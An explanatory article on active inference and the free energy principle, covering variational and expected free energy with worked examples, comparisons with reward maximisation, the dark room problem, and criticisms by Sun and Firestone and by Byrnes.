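# Active inference as a common account of living, artificial and self-modelling agents

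## What active inference is and where it came from

Active inference is the theory that an agent's perception, learning and action all lower one quantity, variational free energy, which measures how badly the agent's model of the world fits what the agent senses. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues developed it from 2005 as an account of the brain. Its proponents now apply it to cells, whole organisms, robots and artificial intelligence.

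An animal that expects to be warm but feels cold can resolve the mismatch in two ways. It can conclude that night has fallen, when it should expect to feel cold, or it can walk into a patch of sun and feel the warmth it expected. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, identify perception with changing beliefs and action with changing the data. Learning belongs with perception, but it changes the model itself, for instance the animal's estimate of how cold nights usually are. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) lists learning as a third way of lowering the same quantity. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* uses "belief" to mean any probabilistic representation of something unknown, so proponents can apply the word to creatures that hold no opinions.

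### Surprisal and free energy

Active inference takes its vocabulary from Bayesian statistics. An agent receives an observation *o* but cannot directly sense its hidden cause *s*. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each cause before any observation arrives. The likelihood, p(o | s), is the probability of an observation given a cause. Their product is the generative model, p(o, s), a joint probability distribution over observations and hidden causes. Drawing a cause from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood generates simulated data. Bayes' rule uses the same model to infer the probabilities of the causes from an observation, which are called the posterior, p(s | o). Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, give the example of a farmer who knows how soil quality affects crop yields and uses this year's yield to infer the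 quality of the soil.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation, −ln p(o). It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer "surprisal" to the more common "surprise" because the quantity measures how atypical an observation is, not a feeling of surprise.

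To compute its surprisal, an agent would have to add up the probability of the observation under every cause that might have produced it. This is easy for two possible causes, but thirty yes-or-no causes have more than a billion combinations, and for continuous causes the sum becomes an integral that often has no exact solution. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) concludes that real agents cannot compute surprisal. The same sum is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so agents usually cannot compute the exact posterior either.

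Variational methods replace the sum with a search. The agent holds an approximate belief about the causes, q(s), and adjusts it step by step until it fits. Measuring the fit requires the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written KL(q ‖ p), which is the average under q of ln(q/p). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Variational free energy, F, is the average under q of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s). Writing the joint probability as the posterior times p(o) gives its first form, divergence from the posterior plus surprisal:

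F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o)

Because the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than surprisal, and it equals surprisal exactly when the belief matches the posterior. This is the sense in which free energy bounds surprisal from above. As a recipe the formula looks hopeless, since it contains the very two quantities the agent cannot compute. But the joint probability is also the likelihood times the prior, and writing it that way gives a second form, complexity minus accuracy:

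F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − (the average under q of ln p(o | s))

The right-hand side now depends only on the agent's current belief, prior and likelihood, all of which the agent has. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is high when the causes the agent considers likely make the observation probable.

### Food and a smell

Suppose food is either near an animal or not, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. A certain smell has probability 0.8 if food is near and 0.2 if it is not. The animal smells it. The total probability of the smell is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so surprisal is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability is 0.8 that food is near and 0.2 that it is not. The table compares three beliefs the animal might hold after the smell.

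| Belief (near / not near) | Divergence from posterior | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 (unchanged) | 0.223 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 (the posterior) | 0 | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 / 0 (certain) | 0.223 | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

An animal that ignores the smell has a free energy of 0.916. Updating its belief to the posterior lowers this to 0.693, which is the surprisal. If the animal instead becomes certain, its free energy is again 0.916. The certain belief is the most accurate of the three, but it is further from the prior than the smell warrants, and the complexity term cancels the gain in accuracy.

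No belief brings free energy below 0.693 nats. As Buckley and colleagues stress, revising beliefs tightens the bound on surprisal but does not change surprisal itself. To lower surprisal, the animal must act to change what it senses. In this model acting would not help either, because the absence of the smell also has probability 0.5. Action can lower surprisal only if the model makes some observations more probable than others. If the prior for food being near were 0.9, the smell would have a surprisal of 0.301 nats and its absence 1.347, so an animal in odourless surroundings could lower its surprisal by walking until it smelled something. Its expectation of food then plays the role that a desire for food plays in ordinary descriptions. Planning such a walk requires a further quantity, expected free energy, because the animal does not yet have the observations that the walk would produce.

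The usual explanation for why an animal should keep surprisal low is that it can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. For a fish, nearly all of these are under water, and a fish that often met conditions untypical of fish would soon die. Friston and colleagues express this mathematically by assuming that the agent is in equilibrium with its environment. The long-run average of its surprisal then equals the entropy, or spread, of its sensory states, so keeping average surprisal low is the same as staying within a narrow range of sensations. Since the agent cannot compute surprisal, it lowers the upper bound on surprisal instead.

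This argument has a gap because it uses "probable" in two senses. The fish stays alive by avoiding conditions that are in fact rare for living fish, but it can only minimise improbability according to its own model. The two kinds of improbability coincide if the model is good. An animal with a bad model could die in conditions that its model treats as probable, so Buckley and colleagues apply the argument to organisms that are "well adapted", perhaps as a result of evolution.

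### Where the ideas came from

The oldest source of active inference is Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, who described perception as unconscious inference. Many arrangements of objects could produce the same image on the retina, and Helmholtz saw that the perceiver must use prior knowledge to choose among them. Friston, in *The Bayesian brain, free energy and psychopathology*, quotes his rule that we always imagine such objects as would have to be present to make the same impression on the nerves. Helmholtz also gave thermodynamics its notion of free energy, but he never connected it to his account of perception.

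Active inference took the idea of regulation from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. The founders of cybernetics explained purposeful action as reducing the difference between a desired state and a sensed one, as when a body that is too warm sweats. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby belonged to this movement. His 1970 theorem with Roger Conant, that a good regulator must model what it regulates, is a standard reference in the active inference literature.

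The mathematics came from machine learning. According to Gottwald and Braun, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced variational Bayesian inference in 1993. Two years later, Peter Dayan, Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel built the Helmholtz machine, a neural network with one pathway running upwards from inputs to their hidden causes and another running downwards from causes to simulated inputs. Training lowered variational free energy. Engineers still use this quantity with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound", to train generative models that have no connection with biology.

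Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, applied the scheme to the cerebral cortex. He proposed that fast changes in neural activity lower free energy by improving the brain's estimate of what caused a sensation, and slow changes in the strength of connections lower it by improving the model. That paper dealt with perception and learning. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, added action, because a system can lower its free energy either by changing the distribution it encodes or by changing how it samples the environment.

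"Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?" (Friston and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated agent whose generative model was a Lorenz attractor, a set of equations for a looping, chaotic path. In the agent's actual environment, everything decayed to rest if left alone. But the agent expected, with great confidence, to travel along the chaotic path, and it did so by acting to cancel the difference between the motion it expected and the motion it sensed. When an outside force pushed the agent, it compensated, and its path barely changed. With action switched off, the same force made it drift around the resting point. In the same paper, another agent solved a standard control problem, driving a car up a hill, without any notion of reward. Both results are proofs of concept in simulation, and in both the experimenters specified the agent's expectations.

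### Four things under similar names

Writers in this field often use the names of several different ideas interchangeably. For example, the IAI magazine article *Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it* calls active inference "(almost) synonymous" with the free energy principle. The distinction matters because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

The free energy principle is the claim that any system that persists and keeps a boundary, technically defined as a Markov blanket, can be described as minimising variational free energy. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) treats the principle, like calculus, as a piece of mathematics that no experiment could refute. Experiments can test the particular models that researchers build with it. A successful experiment therefore supports the model tested, and supports the principle only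 as a convenient way of arriving at such models.

Active inference is the account of perception and action as free energy minimisation. The term also covers the agent designs built on that account. Engineers can judge these designs by their performance and use them without taking a view on whether brains or cells minimise free energy.

Predictive coding is a process theory, a testable proposal about how a particular system minimises free energy. In Friston's 2005 version, higher levels of the cortex send predictions to lower levels, which send back the errors, and activity settles when the errors are as small as possible. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, minimising free energy amounts to minimising squared prediction errors, with more weight on the more reliable ones. If the proposal is right, connections between cortical areas should run in both directions, and the brain's electrical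 response to an unexpected stimulus should shrink as the stimulus becomes familiar. The wider theory could still hold if those predictions failed, since other algorithms also minimise variational free energy. Predictive coding does not by itself account for movement. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the usual addition, in which the motor system predicts the sensations of a moving limb and reflexes fulfil the prediction by moving it.

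Thermodynamic free energy is a physical quantity, energy minus temperature times entropy, that measures how much work can be extracted from a system at constant temperature and volume. Variational free energy depends on a belief and an observation, and it cannot be measured with an instrument. They share a name because both have the form of an energy-like term minus an entropy. Friston's wording did not always distinguish them. The abstract of the 2005 paper refers to "the brain's free energy, as defined in statistical physics", whereas the 2009 paper warns against confusing the two. Gottwald and Braun accept that the two can be formally related but regard their motivations as distinct.

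They also point out that many other error measures have their minimum in the same place as variational free energy. Saying that a belief minimises free energy relative to a model is therefore rather like saying that a number minimises its squared distance from a target. On this view, most of what we learn from an active inference explanation must come from the model and from the reasons for ascribing it to the system.

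That bears on three larger claims that proponents make for the theory. The first is that it describes all agents. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* traces how the principle was extended from perception and action to the evolution and development of the brain and then to life itself, and OECS adds immune systems and the spread of information through social networks. The second is that it can unite theories of life that developed separately, including homeostasis (the maintenance of a steady internal state) and autopoiesis (a living system's continual production of its own components and boundary). The third is that a theory in which goals are expectations helps us understand, and perhaps build, artificial systems that pursue goals.

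## How an active inference agent chooses what to do

Active inference agents compare plans by their expected free energy, and lower is better. A plan's expected free energy is lower when its predicted outcomes fit the agent's preferences more closely and when the agent expects to learn more from it.

### The standard agent and its cycle

Consider an animal at a junction. Food is in the left arm or the right arm, with probability 0.5 each. The animal can enter an arm, look at a cue that shows which arm holds the food, or face a blank wall. Once it enters an arm, it has to stay there.

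The standard agent for such a problem moves through a finite set of states in discrete time steps. Its generative model is a partially observable Markov decision process, as defined in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020). In this example, the hidden state consists of the positions of the animal and the food. The initial beliefs are that the animal is at the junction and that the food is equally likely to be on either side. Besides the likelihood, p(o | s), the model has transition probabilities, which describe how each action changes the state. For example, walking moves the animal but not the food.

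The agent also needs a preference prior, C(o), a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as its goal. In this example, the prior assigns 0.79 to finding food, 0.03 to finding an empty arm, and 0.06 each to seeing the cue point left, seeing it point right and seeing the wall. These numbers represent the animal's preferences, which differ from its forecast of an even chance of food in either arm. Some earlier papers wrote both the preference and forecast distributions as P(o), but Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) insist on separating them in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*.

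Each cycle begins with inference, in which the agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state from a new observation, as the animal did with the smell of food. It then scores its policies. In active inference a policy is a sequence of actions, such as "cue, then left", whereas in reinforcement learning the word means a rule that assigns actions to states. For each policy, the agent predicts the states it would pass through and the observations it would receive, then uses these predictions to compute the expected free energy, G. Four actions give 16 two-step policies but more than a million ten-step policies, so practical programs search selectively. One method abandons a policy as soon as its running total of G is well above the best score so far.

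The agent gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G). For each possible first action, it adds up the probabilities of the policies that begin with that action, then takes the action with the highest total. The environment returns a new observation, and the cycle starts again.

If the animal does not know how reliable the cue is, it can also learn this from experience by treating the reliability as an unknown parameter. Expected free energy then gains another term, which Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call novelty in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. This term lowers the expected free energy of plans that the agent expects to teach it about the parameters.

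### Two formulas for one score

One common definition of expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) + (the average under q(s | π) of H[p(o | s)])

Here π is a policy, q(s | π) and q(o | π) are the states and observations the agent predicts under it, and H is entropy, the average surprisal of a distribution. Risk is the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would remain even if the agent knew the state.

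Another definition is minus information gain minus expected preference:

G(π) = −(the average under q(o | π) of KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) )) − (the average under q(o | π) of ln C(o))

Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. Expected preference, which many papers call pragmatic or extrinsic value, is high when the agent predicts outcomes it prefers.

The two formulas agree if the posterior, q(s | o, π), is exact. By Bayes' rule, q(s | o, π) / q(s | π) = p(o | s) / q(o | π). Taking logarithms and averaging shows that information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Risk is minus the sum of this entropy and expected preference. Adding ambiguity to risk therefore gives minus the sum of information gain and expected preference. If the posterior is only approximate, an extra term appears. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*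 (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) identifies this term as the divergence between the approximate posterior and the true one.

The table applies both formulas to a single step at the junction, with values in nats. "Preference cost" is expected preference with its sign reversed. Two extra rows cover a cue that is right only 80% of the time, like the smell in the earlier example, and a cue that points left or right at random.

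| Action | Risk | Ambiguity | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm | 1.18 | 0 | 1.87 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Look at the cue | 2.12 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.69 | 2.12 |
| Look at an 80% reliable cue | 2.12 | 0.50 | 2.81 | 0.19 | 2.62 |
| Look at a random cue | 2.12 | 0.69 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Face the wall | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |

On preference alone, looking at the cue and facing the wall both score 2.81. Because of the information term, the agent gives looking at the cue twice the probability of facing the wall. It would still favour the cue if it liked the cue's two outcomes less than the wall, as long as the preference prior made each of them more than half as probable as the wall. A random cue has no such advantage over the wall, because its ambiguity cancels its lower risk.

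However, entering an arm scores better than either. An agent that looks only one step ahead will guess, since an arm is just as informative as the cue and might contain food. The animal will check the cue first only if it looks two steps ahead.

| Plan | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the cue, then enter the arm it indicates | 3.05 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
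| Guess an arm and stay there | 3.74 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| Look at the cue, then enter the left arm regardless | 4.68 | 0.69 | 3.99 |

Checking the cue now has the best score because knowing where the food is makes the animal more likely to eat. The information term doesn't affect the ranking, since all three plans end with the animal knowing where the food is and so gain the same 0.69 nats. Without that term, the order stays the same, with 3.05 for checking the cue and 3.74 for guessing. A reward maximiser that plans ahead would therefore also check the cue.

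The example assumes that the animal cannot leave an empty arm and try the other. If it could, guessing and then switching would score 1.41, and the cue would not be worth the detour. The example also assumes that the second action can depend on what the cue shows, as it does in the winning plan. A policy in active inference is a fixed sequence of actions, and among these, guessing and staying has the lowest score. To include the better plan, an agent has to anticipate how it will respond to observations it has not yet made. Sophisticated inference, a later version of the planner, does this by working through the beliefs the agent would hold after each possible observation.

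### Where the score comes from

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the free energy principle. If everything about an agent changes to minimise free energy, its choice of policy must minimise it too. An agent that expected to choose otherwise would not minimise free energy. Future free energy depends on observations the agent has not yet made, so the agent must minimise the expected value of free energy.

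Millidge and colleagues accept that this argument shows the need for some measure of future free energy but deny that expected free energy is the natural one. They take the formula for variational free energy, make the distributions depend on a policy, average over the predicted observations and call the result the free energy of the future. Like variational free energy, it is an upper bound on surprisal, in this case the surprisal of future observations under the agent's preferences. In the cue example, with exact posteriors, it equals the preference cost, which is 2.81 for both the cue and the wall, so an agent that minimised it over one step would have no reason to look at the cue.

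Millidge and colleagues make the stronger claim that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. The complexity term of variational free energy, averaged over future observations, is the expected information gain, and it acts as a penalty in the free energy of the future. Whether this penalty makes the agent avoid information depends on how preferences enter its model. In the cue example, better expected accuracy exactly offsets the penalty, so the agent is indifferent to information. Either result undermines the usual argument. Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, so on this analysis an agent that minimises it is curious "by construction".

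As an alternative, they propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. It also contains an information gain term, and it reduces to variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so one quantity could serve for both perception and planning. But it equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, the term that made the random cue unattractive. An agent using this score would give the random cue 2.12, the same as the reliable one, and would choose to watch it over the wall.

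Working within active inference, Champion and colleagues ask whether a single definition yields all four formulations they collect from the literature. Two are the formulas above, with risk measured over observations. The third measures risk over hidden states, and the fourth combines the entropy of future states with an "expected energy". If the definition is risk over observations plus ambiguity, the information gain formula equals it exactly, while the third and fourth formulations equal each other and are upper bounds on it. But Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification in the literature for starting from this definition. Risk over states plus ambiguity does have a justification, because it follows from assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states. Under that definition, however, the two formulas above are only lower bounds, and lowering a lower bound need not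 lower the quantity it bounds.

Their analysis also implies a limit on the preferences an agent can hold over both states and observations. Suppose there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its own typical observation with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. A designer wants the agent to prefer the first observation with probability 0.8. No distribution over the states yields that figure, since even certainty about the first state yields only 0.6, and solving the equations gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. The formulations are therefore compatible only when some distribution over states produces the preferred observations under the likelihood. The junction example avoids this problem because every outcome is certain in some state. Programs that use only preferences over observations, or only preferences over states, also avoid it. The problem arises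 when someone needs both, or assumes that results for one apply to the other.

In 2023, Friston and colleagues derived the score from the free energy principle and identified conditions under which all four formulations coincide. According to Champion and colleagues, the main condition is that random fluctuations are nearly absent, which for discrete states means that each observation identifies the state. An agent in that position never needs a cue, so the derivation is most secure in cases where agents have little need to seek information.

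### The epistemic-prior theorem

A group at Eindhoven University of Technology has tried to close the gap by changing the agent's model instead of its objective. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, stated the theorem first, and Nuijten and colleagues published a refined version under the same title a year later. Both multiply the generative model by a preference prior over states, C(s), and by three "epistemic priors", written here as e. Variational free energy for the future then becomes:

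F[q] = the average under q of ln [ q(o, s, θ, π) / ( p(o, s, θ, π) C(s) e(π) e(s) e(o, s) ) ]

The letter θ stands for the model's parameters, and o and s now stand for whole sequences of future observations and states. The epistemic priors are:

- e(π) ∝ exp( H[q(s | π)] )
- e(s) ∝ exp( −(the average under q(θ | s) of H[q(o | s, θ)]) )
- e(o, s) ∝ exp( KL( q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s) ) )

The theorem is that, with these priors and a posterior of the form q(o, θ | s) q(s | π) q(π), the free energy splits as follows:

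F[q] = (the average under q(π) of G(π)) + (the average under q of ln [ q(o, s, θ, π) / p(o, s, θ, π) ]) + a constant

G is expected free energy, written as risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty. The second term is complexity, a penalty for moving beliefs away from the model's predictions. Minimising ordinary free energy in the enlarged model thus lowers the expected free energy of the agent's plans, subject to that penalty.

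The proof is mostly a matter of keeping track of terms. Free energy includes the negative logarithm of every factor in the model, so multiplying the model by exp(x) subtracts x from the free energy. The prior e(π) subtracts the entropy of future states, which turns the preference term into risk. In the same way, e(s) adds ambiguity and e(o, s) subtracts novelty.

In effect, the agent assumes before it plans that it will keep many future states open, visit states where it can predict what it will observe, and make observations that teach it about its parameters. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they built the priors to produce this decomposition. Unlike ordinary priors, which are fixed before inference begins, these depend on q, the posterior the agent is trying to infer. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) calls this a self-consistent optimisation problem,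 in which the agent must find a q that minimises a free energy that depends partly on q. In the Eindhoven experiments, standard gradient methods converged reliably.

The theorem therefore answers one of the objections from Millidge and colleagues, that planning needs a different objective from perception. But it does not show that curiosity follows from free energy minimisation alone, because the curiosity comes from the added priors. Proponents now present the matter similarly. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) derives planning from "placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy", which makes the score part of what the agent assumes.

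Nuijten and colleagues tested the priors in a T-shaped maze much like the junction, with a cue that reveals which arm holds the reward. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors visited the cue every time and always reached the rewarded arm. Two comparison agents without these priors never visited the cue and succeeded in 48% and 52% of episodes, no better than guessing. Unlike the reward maximiser in the arithmetic above, they had no reason to check the cue, because their planned actions could depend on their location but not on what the cue had shown. The experiment shows that epistemic priors can compensate for this limitation in planning. It does not show that an agent pursuing reward lacks a motive to seek information.

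*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the effect of the epistemic priors as explicit entropy terms and proves that proper planning also needs a separate "planning correction". Ordinary free energy rewards an agent for being undecided between actions, and the correction cancels that reward. In three grid worlds, agents with both the epistemic terms and the planning correction did better than agents that lacked either. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) keeps the planning correction and extends the epistemic priors to learning, so that an agent also seeks observations that would help it learn how its actions change the world.

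### Comparison with reward maximisation

In reinforcement learning, each state usually has a reward, and the aim is to find the behaviour that maximises expected total reward. Da Costa and colleagues translate rewards into a preference distribution C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), where R(s) is the reward in state s and β sets how sharply the agent prefers high rewards. They first consider an agent that can see which state it is in, so there is no ambiguity, and expected free energy is the expected value of −log C(s) minus the entropy of the predicted future states.

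That entropy term can make the agent forgo reward. Suppose three states have preferences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest score. An action that leads with certainty to the best state scores 0.69. A gamble that leads to the best or second-best state with equal probability scores 0.26, because its spread of outcomes is closer to the spread the agent prefers. The agent therefore takes the gamble, while a reward maximiser would take the certain option. Multiplying β by four sharpens the preferences to about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The certain option then scores 0.14 and the gamble 0.47, so both agents would choose the certain option.

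Da Costa and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As β grows without limit, every policy that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties, in favour of the policy that leaves more future states open. The best behaviour, however, is Bellman optimal, meaning that in every state and at every time the agent acts to maximise the reward it can expect from then on. The best fixed sequence of actions does not always achieve this. The standard active inference scheme is Bellman optimal only when it plans a single step ahead. With longer horizons, it gives weight to future actions that the agent would not choose once it got there.

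Sophisticated inference removes the limitation. It scores an action by its immediate expected free energy plus the expected free energy of the best actions that could follow, working backwards from the final step. In the same limit of large β, this is exactly backward induction, a standard method for finding optimal behaviour, and it is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon. Da Costa and colleagues extend the results to agents that must infer the state from observations. All their proofs assume the agent already knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding.

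With moderate preferences and hidden states, the information term can also make an active inference agent choose differently from a reward maximiser. At the junction this term is at most 0.69 nats, the entropy of an even choice between two arms, whereas the preference term can grow without limit as preferences sharpen. The information term therefore matters most when the options are otherwise nearly equal, or when the agent could not use the information anyway. An animal with one step left and only the cue and the wall to choose from will look at the cue, although the knowledge can no longer lead it to food. A reward maximiser would be indifferent unless its designer had added a bonus for information, as some reinforcement learning researchers do.

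## Goals written as expectations

An animal whose body has cooled to 35 degrees needs to get back to about 37. Ordinary psychology explains what it does next by a belief that it is cold and a desire to be warm. Active inference turns the desire into an expectation. The animal's model gives a high probability to sensing 37 degrees, so a reading of 35 has a high surprisal. The animal lowers this surprisal by shivering or moving into the sun until it senses what it expected. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats the preference prior as a model of homeostatic set points, the values a body must stay close to to survive.

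### Reflexes and plans

The simplest example is moving a limb. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) proposes that the motor cortex sends predictions of proprioceptive sensations, the body's signals about the position of its limbs, rather than commands to the muscles, as in the traditional view. Suppose an elbow is at 90 degrees and the motor cortex predicts the sensations of an elbow at 120. The mismatch drives a reflex that opens the arm until the sensations match the prediction. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes such reflexes as feedback loops whose set points come from the predictions.

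The prediction doesn't specify how hard the muscles should pull, which is why *Reflections on agranular architecture* prefers the word "intentions" to "commands". If someone puts a book on the hand, the mismatch grows and the reflex pulls harder, with no new signal from the cortex.

*The Anatomy of Inference* points out that the brain could also remove the mismatch by revising its prediction to 90 degrees. The brain normally revises predictions about the outside world in this way, but reflexes can make its predictions about the limbs come true.

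Planning applies the same idea over a longer period. The agent assumes that it will get the outcome it prefers and infers which actions would have led there. Suppose a cold animal has an 80% chance of being warm in an hour if it walks to a sunny rock and a 10% chance if it stays put, and it starts by considering both plans equally likely. By Bayes' rule, assuming that it will be warm raises the probability of the walking plan from 50% to 89%, so the animal walks. Expected free energy refines this calculation by also counting what the agent would learn on the way. Reflexes then move the limbs to the positions that the chosen plan predicts.

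### The dark room

If agents act to lower surprisal, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen to them. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Proponents reply that surprisal depends on the agent's model. Friston argues that a dark room is surprising because "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". People expect food, light and movement, and a dark room offers none of them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same point with entropy. The agent minimizes the average surprisal of its sensations under its own model, not their variety as such. That model includes expectations that natural selection put there, such as not being dehydrated.

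Suppose an agent's model gives a probability of 0.02 to spending a waking hour in darkness and divides the other 0.98 equally among ten kinds of daylight scene. An hour in darkness has a surprisal of 3.91 nats, compared with 2.32 for an hour in any one of the daylight scenes. The agent therefore lowers its surprisal by leaving a dark, unchanging room, even though the scenes outside vary. An agent with a different model might stay, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might expect to spend long periods in a dark room.

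The calculation holds only if the agent keeps expecting light whatever it experiences. An agent that simply learned from a month in the dark would come to expect darkness and lose its reason to leave.

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that this reply gets the agent out of the room, but they compare it with B. F. Skinner's use of reinforcement to explain behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, and Chomsky replied that reinforcement could then explain any behaviour and so explained none. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in self-prediction, because the explanation now depends on which prior is chosen. We dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds.

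Without a special prior, hunger would not get the agent out of the dark room, because hunger is predictable. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark could correctly predict growing hungrier and then dying. Curiosity is more promising. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent minimising free energy over the long term will explore, and that its curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics. But three of the paper's four authors, Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz, also wrote the analysis described earlier, which found that expected free energy produces curiosity by construction. People also leave dark rooms to ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which need not improve their predictions in the long run.

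In *Controlled Optimism*, their reply of the same year, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer the charge of triviality by arguing that explanations based on desires can be circular too, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to act charitably. They also argue that active inference makes testable claims once a modeller has specified an organism, its surroundings and the states it must stay in to survive, because the rest of its behaviour has to follow.

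This is a good answer when the modeller has evidence for the prior other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Physiologists can measure the temperatures at which a body fails, and a prior built on those measurements could make false predictions about what the animal will do. A modeller who infers an expectation of giving to charity from the donations themselves cannot test it in this way. Klein adds in his own letter that even a theory that fits all behaviour may not explain how motivation works.

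### Why doesn't the agent just change its mind?

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. If I find no milk in the fridge, I should stop believing there is some, but I have no reason to stop wanting it. Active inference uses probability distributions for both beliefs and desires, so its proponents have to explain why evidence changes some of them and not others. Sun and Firestone ask why a thirsty person who predicted a drink and found none should go and find water when revising the prediction would be easier.

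One answer is that some predictions, perhaps including "I drink when I am thirsty", are fixed and can't be changed by evidence. But thirsty people sometimes don't drink, because they are fasting, on hunger strike or near unsafe water. The prediction could include these exceptions, but some would have to be learned, since nobody is born knowing the rules of a religious fast. As more exceptions are added, the prediction comes to describe what people do instead of explaining it.

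Van de Cruys and colleagues answer by appealing to precision, the confidence an agent places in an expectation or a sensation. For a bell curve, precision is one divided by the variance. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the expectation of being fed. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics and then does badly may lower the precision of that expectation and revise it, so that what worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief. The agent's model also contains expectations about whether to revise an expectation or act to fulfil it.

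However, the more precision an animal gives to its expected body temperature, the less accurate its belief about its actual temperature becomes. If an expectation of 37 degrees has nine times the precision of a sensation of 35, the best estimate is their weighted average, 36.8. With the weights reversed, it is 35.2. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept something like this. They call the predictions "optimistic", concede that the optimism is not rational in the classical sense, and cite evidence that people with clinical depression are both more realistic and less motivated.

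The standard planning agent avoids the distortion because its forecast and its preference prior are separate distributions, and evidence changes only the forecast. The agent can therefore believe that it is at exactly 35 degrees and still prefer 37.

That makes the preference prior look much like a utility function. The exponential formula turns rewards into preferences, and the logarithm of a preference prior can in turn serve as a utility function. Kiefer acknowledges that in practice the prior works much like an "*ad hoc* reward function". But he denies that a separate preference distribution is fundamental to the theory, since some versions use one model, averaged over the agent's possible actions, for both prediction and preference. The belief-desire objection applies again to those versions. It is hard to see how proponents can use a single distribution and still keep an agent's wishes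 from affecting its forecasts.

### Byrnes's criticism and a reply

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, criticized the free energy principle in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), which he updated in December 2024 with a version of the belief-desire objection. He observes that we can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, and considers this common-sense fact incompatible with the foundations of active inference.

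Byrnes also thinks that the theory stretches the word "prediction" too far. A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal meant to match a future one, and its makers revise the model when the two differ. A mechanical thermostat does nothing like this, although one can describe it as "predicting" a constant temperature that the heater then brings about. Byrnes asks what would happen if two thermostats controlled one heater, which came on only when both called for heat. The room would stay near the lower of the two settings, which is easy to work out if one thinks of the system as feedback control and harder if one thinks of the thermostats as making predictions.

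Byrnes's most substantial argument is that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms to learn predictions and actions. He reasons that when a prediction fails, the senses show what the agent should have predicted, but when an action fails, nothing shows which other action would have worked. Changing predictions to match the world is therefore a supervised learning problem, while changing the world to match predictions is a reinforcement learning problem. In the discussion under his post, he adds that mixing the two invites wishful thinking. He says people do not keep opening their wallets expecting to find a wad of cash because the brain updates beliefs and desires in different ways.

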